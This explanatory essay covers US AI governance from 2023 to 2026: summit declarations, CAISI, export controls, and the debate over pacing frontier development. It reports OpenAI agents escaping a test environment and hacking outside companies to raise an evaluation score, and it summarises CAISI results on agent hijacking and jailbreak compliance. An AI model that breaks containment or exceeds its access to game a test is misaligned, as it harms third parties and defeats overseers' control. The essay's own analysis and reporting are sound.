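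A boycott might still make sense if the forum can achieve little without the United States. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. A body without influence over the companies behind those platforms would govern only part of the industry, and China would gain less from dominating it. But the boycott stops working if other governments write the forum's ideas into their own laws, because American companies must then follow rules the United States had no part in drafting in order to sell there. Axios pointed to another risk, that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

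The Plan's instruction assumes that American officials can change these bodies by arguing inside them. That is hard to reconcile with total rejection, unless the administration intends to take part only to block new rules. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed that the United States took a different tone at the Security Council in 2025 than it had before.

### Elected governments should make the laws

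Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", because peoples have different needs and interests. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would legislate and regulate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

The case for national rules over global governance is the administration's most principled argument. Laws restrict what people may do, and voters can remove the legislators who make them but not international officials. Countries also differ in what they need from AI, so a rule that suits a rich country with large AI companies may harm a poor one that is still trying to get access to the technology.

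Kratsios said that the public would not trust AI without policies to safeguard its interests, and that companies needed regulatory certainty. He preferred to update existing rules sector by sector, so that companies could see new regulation as a sensible development of what was already in place. He wanted legislators to write a national framework that would protect children, intellectual property, workers, families and communities, and prevent censorship.

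Most of these are domestic matters, and the case for deciding them nationally is strong. The earlier declarations did not threaten national decision-making, since the Bletchley text already allowed for the national differences Kratsios was asking for.

Frontier AI creates a different problem, because a country's laws do not protect its people from what happens elsewhere. If a developer abroad fails to secure a model that can help with cyberattacks, the victims may live in countries with excellent laws. The Plan applies this reasoning to biology. It requires institutions with federal research funding to obtain synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and calls for work with allies "to ensure international adoption". It would be odd to think that screening has to be international but that testing models that might help design a pathogen does not.

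The administration also applies unevenly the principle that elected governments should make the rules for their own people. That principle would let the EU regulate the American products that Europeans use, but Vance objected to such regulation. Within the United States, the administration seems to favor national rules over state ones. The Plan says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws, but also that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome ones.

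The timing of national legislation was also uncertain. In February 2026 Kratsios said that the administration was seeking to support legislators "as they construct" a framework, and in September he still spoke of it in the future tense. The argument justifies replacing international rules with national ones, but it is weaker where the national rules have yet to be written.

### Exports, chip controls and testing in place of common rules

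The administration's other arguments are about why it dislikes international rules. It uses its argument about American leadership to try to explain what would keep people safe without them.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes AI as a race for "global dominance". On this view, some country will lead in AI, and its technology and values will spread. If the United States holds back while China does not, the world will still get powerful AI, but from a less trustworthy source. The argument concludes that the United States should stay ahead, supply its friends, deny its adversaries the best chips, and use its lead to study new dangers before others can exploit them.

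The Plan gives agencies the following tasks:

| Instrument | What agencies are to do | How it might take the place of a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | The Commerce Department gathers proposals from groups of companies for packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards. Other agencies help to close deals that meet American security requirements. | Partners adopt American standards when they buy the products. |
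| Chip controls | Officials explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, monitor their use abroad, and write new controls on parts of chipmaking machines. | Adversaries lack computing power, whatever they have or have not promised. |
| Alignment of allies | Diplomats persuade allies to adopt matching controls, and the United States can penalise those that supply what it withholds. | A few supplier countries act together without waiting for a treaty. |
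| Security testing | CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with their developers and checks adversaries' models for backdoors and other threats. | The United States gets early warning without negotiating shared limits. |

The penalties for allies include secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States restrict some goods made abroad with American technology. The Plan favours "plurilateral" controls (agreements among a limited group of countries) over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

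In New Delhi, Kratsios presented the export programme as a way for other countries to become more independent. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes his message as a rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". By this he meant that a country should own and control good AI systems without trying to make every part itself. He said that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that placed partners such as India in a second tier, and he announced several kinds of help:

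- a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' own companies into the American export packages;
- an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence;
- new AI programmes at four American finance and development agencies, and a new World Bank fund;
- a Tech Prosperity Corps, run through the Peace Corps, to send technically skilled volunteers to importing countries.

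This approach has one advantage over the earlier declarations, which is leverage. A government that breaks the terms of an American export deal could lose access to chips it badly needs, whereas ignoring the Seoul texts risked only some embarrassment. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports aimed at global adoption of American governance models as well as American technology. The administration thus expects to spread its rules to other countries through trade.

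The Plan is hard to reconcile with the administration's defence of sovereignty. Kratsios promised in New Delhi that the United States would not impose global standards or lock customers in, but the Plan seeks to "drive adoption" of American standards worldwide and threatens allies that depart from American export controls. The Atlantic Council wrote that the Plan treats partners largely as customers or obstacles, and generally tries to make them dependent on American products. A buyer may well prefer to depend on the United States rather than China, but it would still have had little say in the rules.

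Only very large companies can supply most of what goes into a full package of chips, data centres and models. Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The National Champions Initiative may help some foreign firms take part, but an export programme built around such packages could easily help incumbents more than a voluntary safety code would.

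The approach addresses some security dangers better than others. Chip controls can slow an adversary down, and trusted suppliers can reduce the risk of backdoors. Neither protects against an American model that behaves dangerously, and exports would give more people access to such a model. Testing is the relevant safeguard, but the Plan's section on testing directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models without specifying what should happen if the results are bad.

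The Plan also argues that because America leads, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This is a good reason to test American models for as long as the lead lasts. The lead depends partly on keeping advanced chips from China, but in mid-July 2025, shortly before the Plan appeared, Trump reversed a ban and pledged to let Nvidia and AMD sell some of these chips there.

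The comparison with joint restraint is somewhat misleading, because the United States had never agreed to any. None of the declarations of 2023 and 2024 required it to slow or stop AI development. The Biden administration restricted chip exports while leading the network of safety institutes, so a country can compete with China and still compare test results with partner countries. The argument for leadership gives strong reasons to compete but hardly any to stop sharing those results.

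### "Super intelligence" and the autumn of 2026

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He wanted American government documents to use "super intelligence", or SI, and hoped the rest of the world would follow, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had used it in roughly that sense at the Security Council a year earlier, when he described super intelligence as "on the horizon". Trump uses the term more broadly, to include the chatbots that people already have. This broader use makes it harder to distinguish a proposal to control a possible future technology from a proposal to control all AI. When Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that the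 United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", he was talking about AI in general.

In his speech, Trump repeated the argument for leadership. He said that whoever wins the race in super intelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said he would not stifle its growth, but added that the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers if necessary.

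Kratsios said more about safeguards than he had in 2025. He listed work with frontier companies on testing new capabilities, clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for cybersecurity weaknesses, and guidance on how existing law applies to harmful uses. He still called for "permissionless innovation", but balanced with safety. He also said that the United States supported international dialogue on emerging technologies, as long as it did not lead to global governance. This position was softer than his attack in New Delhi on the Global Dialogue, and it left room for talks with other governments, including China.

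In November, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." Then, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "globalist" regulation. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are American, and Kratsios's September speech points to that reading. By then the administration had become more willing to talk about safeguards at home, but its opposition to international regulation had not changed.

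## The opposing cases: a damaging withdrawal, or little to withdraw from

Two groups reject the administration's account. Defenders of the 2023 and 2024 commitments think they were useful and that the United States did damage by turning away from them. Sceptics think the commitments were so weak that the United States gave up very little. The United States never formally withdrew from any of the texts, so "withdrawal" here means its turn against this kind of joint work.

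The defenders include academics, think tanks and UN officials, and in 2026 many employees of AI companies made a related argument. The sceptics are harder to name, because most of the people who documented the commitments' weaknesses wanted better commitments. Few of them would say the American turn did no harm. But the sceptical case rests mainly on their findings, which include most of the existing measurements.

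### The case that the withdrawal did damage

The defenders' basic argument is that AI risks cross borders. The journalist Robert Wright made this case in Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* in September 2025, days after Kratsios promised the Security Council that the United States would safeguard national sovereignty. Wright replied that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from international disasters, such as a pandemic from a weapon that someone abroad makes with AI's help, or a cyberthreat that copies and adapts itself.

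Wright also worried about the race between the United States and China. He argued that as one country gets close to building superintelligence, the other has a growing incentive to cripple its AI programme, by military force if necessary. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warned that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. National rules cannot remove this danger, because it comes from what each country fears the other will do.

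Another argument is that no agreement on frontier AI can achieve much without the country where most of the leading developers are based. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of CSIS wrote that meaningful global governance is difficult without "the leading technology holder". Other governments can set conditions for models sold in their own markets but cannot send inspectors into an American laboratory while a model is in training. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and researchers together to discuss limits on AI. He told Axios he wanted a global regime "with full U.S. support". No American officials spoke at the group's event during the UN meetings of September 2025, although people from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes did.

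More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a letter that week calling for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI. Wright was disappointed that so few safety researchers were saying the same thing. David Krueger, an AI researcher who signed, told him that almost everyone he knew in the field had supported international cooperation five or ten years earlier. Krueger thought some had come to believe that America must beat China, while others were being opportunistic or afraid to disagree with people in power.

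The defenders also think that American absence gives China influence. In Caroli and Mande's view, China sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership and win goodwill, and Washington's rejection reinforced a "leadership vacuum" that Beijing seemed ready to fill. They pointed out that non-binding cooperation on AI did not start with the Democrats, since the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, both during Trump's first term. But they also said China's heavy investment in standards bodies had produced mixed results, so American absence does not guarantee Chinese control.

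The last argument is that if several institutes use comparable methods and share their test results, each can tell sooner whether a dangerous behaviour is a quirk of one model or a wider problem. The same goes for accidents, which is why the G7's Hiroshima code asked developers to share information about incidents. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automating AI research and on ways to verify that others follow them. If the United States left such exchanges, its partners would lose access to the institute closest to the leading companies, and Americans would lose what foreign testers learned.

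Guterres also said that time was short. He told a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026 that people alive now may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

These arguments make a good case for some kind of international cooperation, but they are less convincing about what the United States destroyed in 2025. None of the defenders showed that the Bletchley or Seoul declarations had made a pandemic or a cyberattack less likely, and Wright conceded that effective global governance was already a very remote prospect. The claim about lost information is the most concrete, but the network had completed only one joint test before 2025, and it was a pilot.

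### The calls to pace development in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs his own company.

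The signatories worried about the use of AI to develop more AI. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both be better off if they slowed down together. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other, which builds the dangerous model anyway, so both keep going. The same reasoning applies to two governments.

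The letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing such work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that this was a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) suggested that the signatories had chosen cautious words because the administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with few clear rules.

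In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. In 2023, he had thought slowing down made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind partly because AI was now speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

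He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
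- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

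Companies that profit from fast progress were now asking for help slowing down, which is some evidence that they took the danger seriously. But they had other interests too. Outlook India noted that Anthropic had begun preparing for a possible public share offering. A common limit on the pace of development could also protect the companies already in the lead, the kind of outcome Vance had warned governments about.

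The two calls support part of the defenders' case, namely that neither a company nor a country can safely slow down alone and that any joint effort needs Washington's support. But they do not defend the earlier declarations, none of which limited the speed of development. Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Anthropic had made a similar case in *2028* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step that November as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The administration could accept much of this without changing its position on the UN.

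### The case that there was little to withdraw from

Because none of the texts legally bound the United States, sceptics argue that the government had no protection to give up. That seems right legally, but people sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, so whether these promises mattered depends on what the people who made them did.

Governments had promised very little that anyone could check, so most of the evidence is about companies. The most detailed study concerns eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. They included testing, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights. The companies made these promises to one government, but they were voluntary, like the G7's Hiroshima code.

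*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores sixteen companies on whether public evidence shows they met each one. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

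A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their weights, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models. A high score can mislead too, since a company may have tested its models for its own reasons. The study therefore measures whether the public could check the promises better than it measures whether they worked. Its evidence ends in December 2024, so the Trump administration cannot have caused the gaps. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them.

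At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks. Each also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

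In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept their promise. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve that December. Six other signatories had published no framework, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but neither had France's Mistral or America's Inflection.

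*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have managed risk for decades. A more serious problem is that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word. The scores cover only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

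Some of the promises also became weaker. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy under which it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and its reviewers largely share its concerns, so its grades deserve some caution, though the change at Anthropic is well documented.

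The evidence supports the sceptics' claim that compliance was already uneven before Trump took office. The pledges may still have had some effect, since twelve companies published frameworks and several of them might not have done so without the Seoul summit.

Sceptics also argue that the summits were already moving away from safety. Their main example is the Paris statement, which negotiators began drafting while Biden was president. Many people wanted this change. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green regretted the American refusal to sign but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. China's record suggests another reason for the drift. It signed in Paris but not in Seoul (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), and the Seoul texts were more specific on safety. Three summits are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger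 group of signatories might well be able to agree only on vaguer wording. Caroli and Mande described a similar outcome at the UN as a "minimum common denominator".

Lastly, the sceptics argue that the agreements that matter are those between the main powers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause inferred that both the United States and China would have to take part. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, did not expect a treaty from the two countries' talks in September 2026, but urged them to discuss loss of control and the speed of development because recent accidents had made both urgent. Neither a joint pause nor these talks would depend on a summit declaration.

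The main powers may not want an agreement either. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. If the two governments cannot agree, the sceptics are right that the declarations achieved little, but the sceptics have no better alternative to offer.

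### How the two sides answer each other

The defenders can reply that voluntary promises sometimes turn into law, and Stelling and colleagues describe two cases. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Legislators thus found frameworks useful even when companies wrote them badly. This is a good answer to the claim that non-binding texts achieve nothing, but it also means that part of the benefit survived the American turn.

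The defenders can also reply that poor compliance is a reason to improve the promises. Wang and colleagues recommended commitments that are more precise, fit each company's role, and can be verified by the public. The US government was best placed to ask American companies for this, but it lost interest. Anthropic's change of policy also helps the defenders' case, because when a company drops a promise that its competitors have not matched, and does so for that reason, this is an argument for joint commitments.

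The sceptics' best answer is that the United States might have achieved little by staying. The Biden administration supported joint work on AI throughout, yet nobody had agreed on thresholds for severe risk by the time it left office. Two more years of American signatures might not have produced them. Chinese leadership of a UN body would not be a serious loss either if the body could not influence developers. The sceptics can add that Amodei and the signatories of the July letter asked for ways to verify and slow development, which no earlier text provided.

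Defenders can partly answer this, because even an agreement between two powers needs verification methods that other countries trust. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* pointed to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. It argued that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped shape. It also gave the counterexample of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Software may be closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones in this respect, since it is also easier to hide than a reactor.

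Both sides can also answer the administration. The defenders can repeat that Americans cannot vote on how a foreign company guards its models. Tasioulas and colleagues argued that "America First", taken as a principle, must leave other countries free to put themselves first. They took Vance's point about large companies seriously, but thought it called for strong antitrust enforcement, which they doubted the administration would provide.

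The sceptics can point out that a text too weak to protect anyone is also too weak to threaten American sovereignty. The administration can answer that it was trying to stop weak texts from becoming stronger. The defenders' examples from California and the EU suggest this can happen, although the lawmakers in both cases were elected, not international officials.

### Where the facts could decide

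Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead. But the three positions also make different predictions about what followed the American turn. No single observation would settle the matter, because governments and companies may have changed course for other reasons. Five questions can still separate the positions:

- Did American safety work end? It would support the defenders if CAISI stopped testing frontier models, or stopped sharing methods and results with its partners. If both continued, the sceptics could say that the country gave up little more than a name. The administration's claim that national testing is enough needs stronger evidence, such as a bad test result that changed how a company released a model.
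- Did American opposition stop the UN process? If the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue failed to start, or started and then stalled for lack of American support, the defenders were right that the United States is indispensable. If they went ahead, the next thing to look for is a government or developer that did something differently because of them. Without one, the sceptics' doubts would stand. Texts that closely followed Chinese proposals would support the warning about a vacuum.
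- Did the summit declarations change? The test is whether passages on testing, severe risks and loss of control disappeared before or after Washington began to object. If they had gone before January 2025, the sceptics are right about the drift. If they were present in later drafts and American negotiators had them removed, the defenders are right about the damage.
- What did partner governments do? If they abandoned joint testing or weakened their own laws to match Washington, American influence was as large as the defenders feared. If they carried on by themselves, the damage was smaller. If they moved towards American standards because they found them useful, that would support the administration.
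- Can American-led pacts and talks with China do the same job? They would need to contain specific promises about dangerous models, including American ones, and some way to check them. If they do, both the sceptics and the administration were right to look beyond the summits. If they cover only supply chains and a channel for emergencies, the defenders can say that nothing has replaced what the United States left.

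## Did Washington give up AI safety work? From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it and narrowed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. CAISI kept testing frontier models, signed agreements with more developers than its predecessor had, and stayed in the international network of institutes. Safety work therefore continued, but under unstable leadership, and from the summer of 2026 CAISI published much less about its test results.

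### The old mandate and the new one

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's six tasks. The old institute's aims were broader. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would focus on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarks that help people distinguish real from AI-generated content. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that the institute was to develop standards for transparency, robustness and reliability. Abroad, it had committed to the joint safety work described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*.

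| Subject | US AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | Risks of advanced AI in general, including AI-generated content, with a taskforce on national security | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance and standards | Transparency, robustness and reliability | Security of AI systems, and voluntary standards for industry |
| Work with developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
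| Foreign models | Not among its stated priorities | Capabilities and adoption of adversaries' models, and any backdoors or foreign influence in them |
| Other agencies | Joint testing with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others | Joint testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Role abroad | A common approach to AI safety with partner institutes | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and US "dominance" of international standards |

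The two mandates overlap a good deal. Both bodies tested models by agreement with developers and worked on threats to national security. Lutnick nevertheless claimed that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that under the new body such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had much power to limit them, since its guidance was voluntary and developers could decline its tests.

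The new mandate no longer mentions AI-generated content. It also no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks, although the words "such as" mean the list is not exhaustive. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

The most important omission from the new mandate is loss of human control, which ministers in Seoul had named as a danger. The closest phrase is "covert, malicious behavior", which CAISI is to look for in adversaries' systems. The mandate also directs CAISI to find threats in American systems, so it could test an American model for deception, though this is not a stated priority.

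Lutnick's department probably chose the word "demonstrable" to exclude dangers it considered speculative, in line with what Vance had said in Paris. But dangers that seem speculative can later be demonstrated. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, it was hard to call the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions speculative.

A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn away from reducing long-term risk and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports that reading of the administration's priorities, but it was too early to know how much those priorities would change the testing.

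### More agreements with developers

US AISI announced testing agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI kept both agreements and renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements provide for evaluations before release and for other research.

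CAISI now had arrangements with most of the leading American companies to test their models before release, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that Washington gave up safety work. Such testing gives developers a chance to fix problems before the public can use a model. The arrangements were still voluntary, and a company could presumably stop cooperating if the tests became inconvenient.

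OpenAI said its work with the American and British institutes included studying ChatGPT's capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and later trying to break its AI agents, CyberScoop reported. According to the company, the work with NIST produced insights into two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI wanted to advertise the partnership, but its account shows government staff testing American models for some of the dangers named in the new mandate.

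CAISI also did less publicised technical work. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of model evaluations, an initiative on AI agents, and a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Under another agreement, CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate models during procurement. An agency can refuse to buy a model that performs badly, so these evaluations could matter more than most of CAISI's other tests, which have no built-in consequences.

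The Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing CAISI's three new agreements in the same month that CAISI announced them, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An agreement can remain in force without a web page, so the removal is weak evidence that testing stopped.

### Published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-documented work is on models from China. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Staff ran the models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

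NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
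- R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The results on hijacking and jailbreaking are safety findings, useful to anyone deciding whether to build on these models, while the results on cost and performance are about competition. Lutnick used the evaluation mainly to make a competitive case, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department was both promoting American AI and judging it against a rival, so readers had reason to check the methods.

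The next DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, used fairly sound methods. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to that set before seeing the results. To check that it was running the model properly, it first reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek had reported.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

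pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Staff found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally, and scaled ability so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
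| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On this scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only about two months. V4 nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics but fell well behind on three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. The eight-month figure is therefore an average that would change with a different choice of tests.

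CAISI also found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them. The administration had advertised DeepSeek's higher costs seven months before, so staff could evidently still publish unwelcome findings in May 2026. But the V4 evaluation measures how far China lags behind the United States and provides little evidence about how safe Chinese models are, since it has no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or political content.

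The third evaluation dealt more directly with danger. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders a few days' warning.

They used two tests of hacking ability. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model in this field, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine, but the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

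The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying during the tests.

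For this comparison, the testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. They must have had more access than ordinary customers, which suggests that American developers were still cooperating. Yet all three evaluations used the American models only as a baseline. NIST's list of work includes pre-release tests that the American and British institutes ran together before the renaming, but no comparable published report on an American model after it. CAISI may well have written such reports for developers or other agencies. But the public has seen much more of its testing of Chinese models than of American ones, even though most of the leading models are American.

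### Leadership, money and the halt in publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed his removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, told Lutnick that many people believed the same. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

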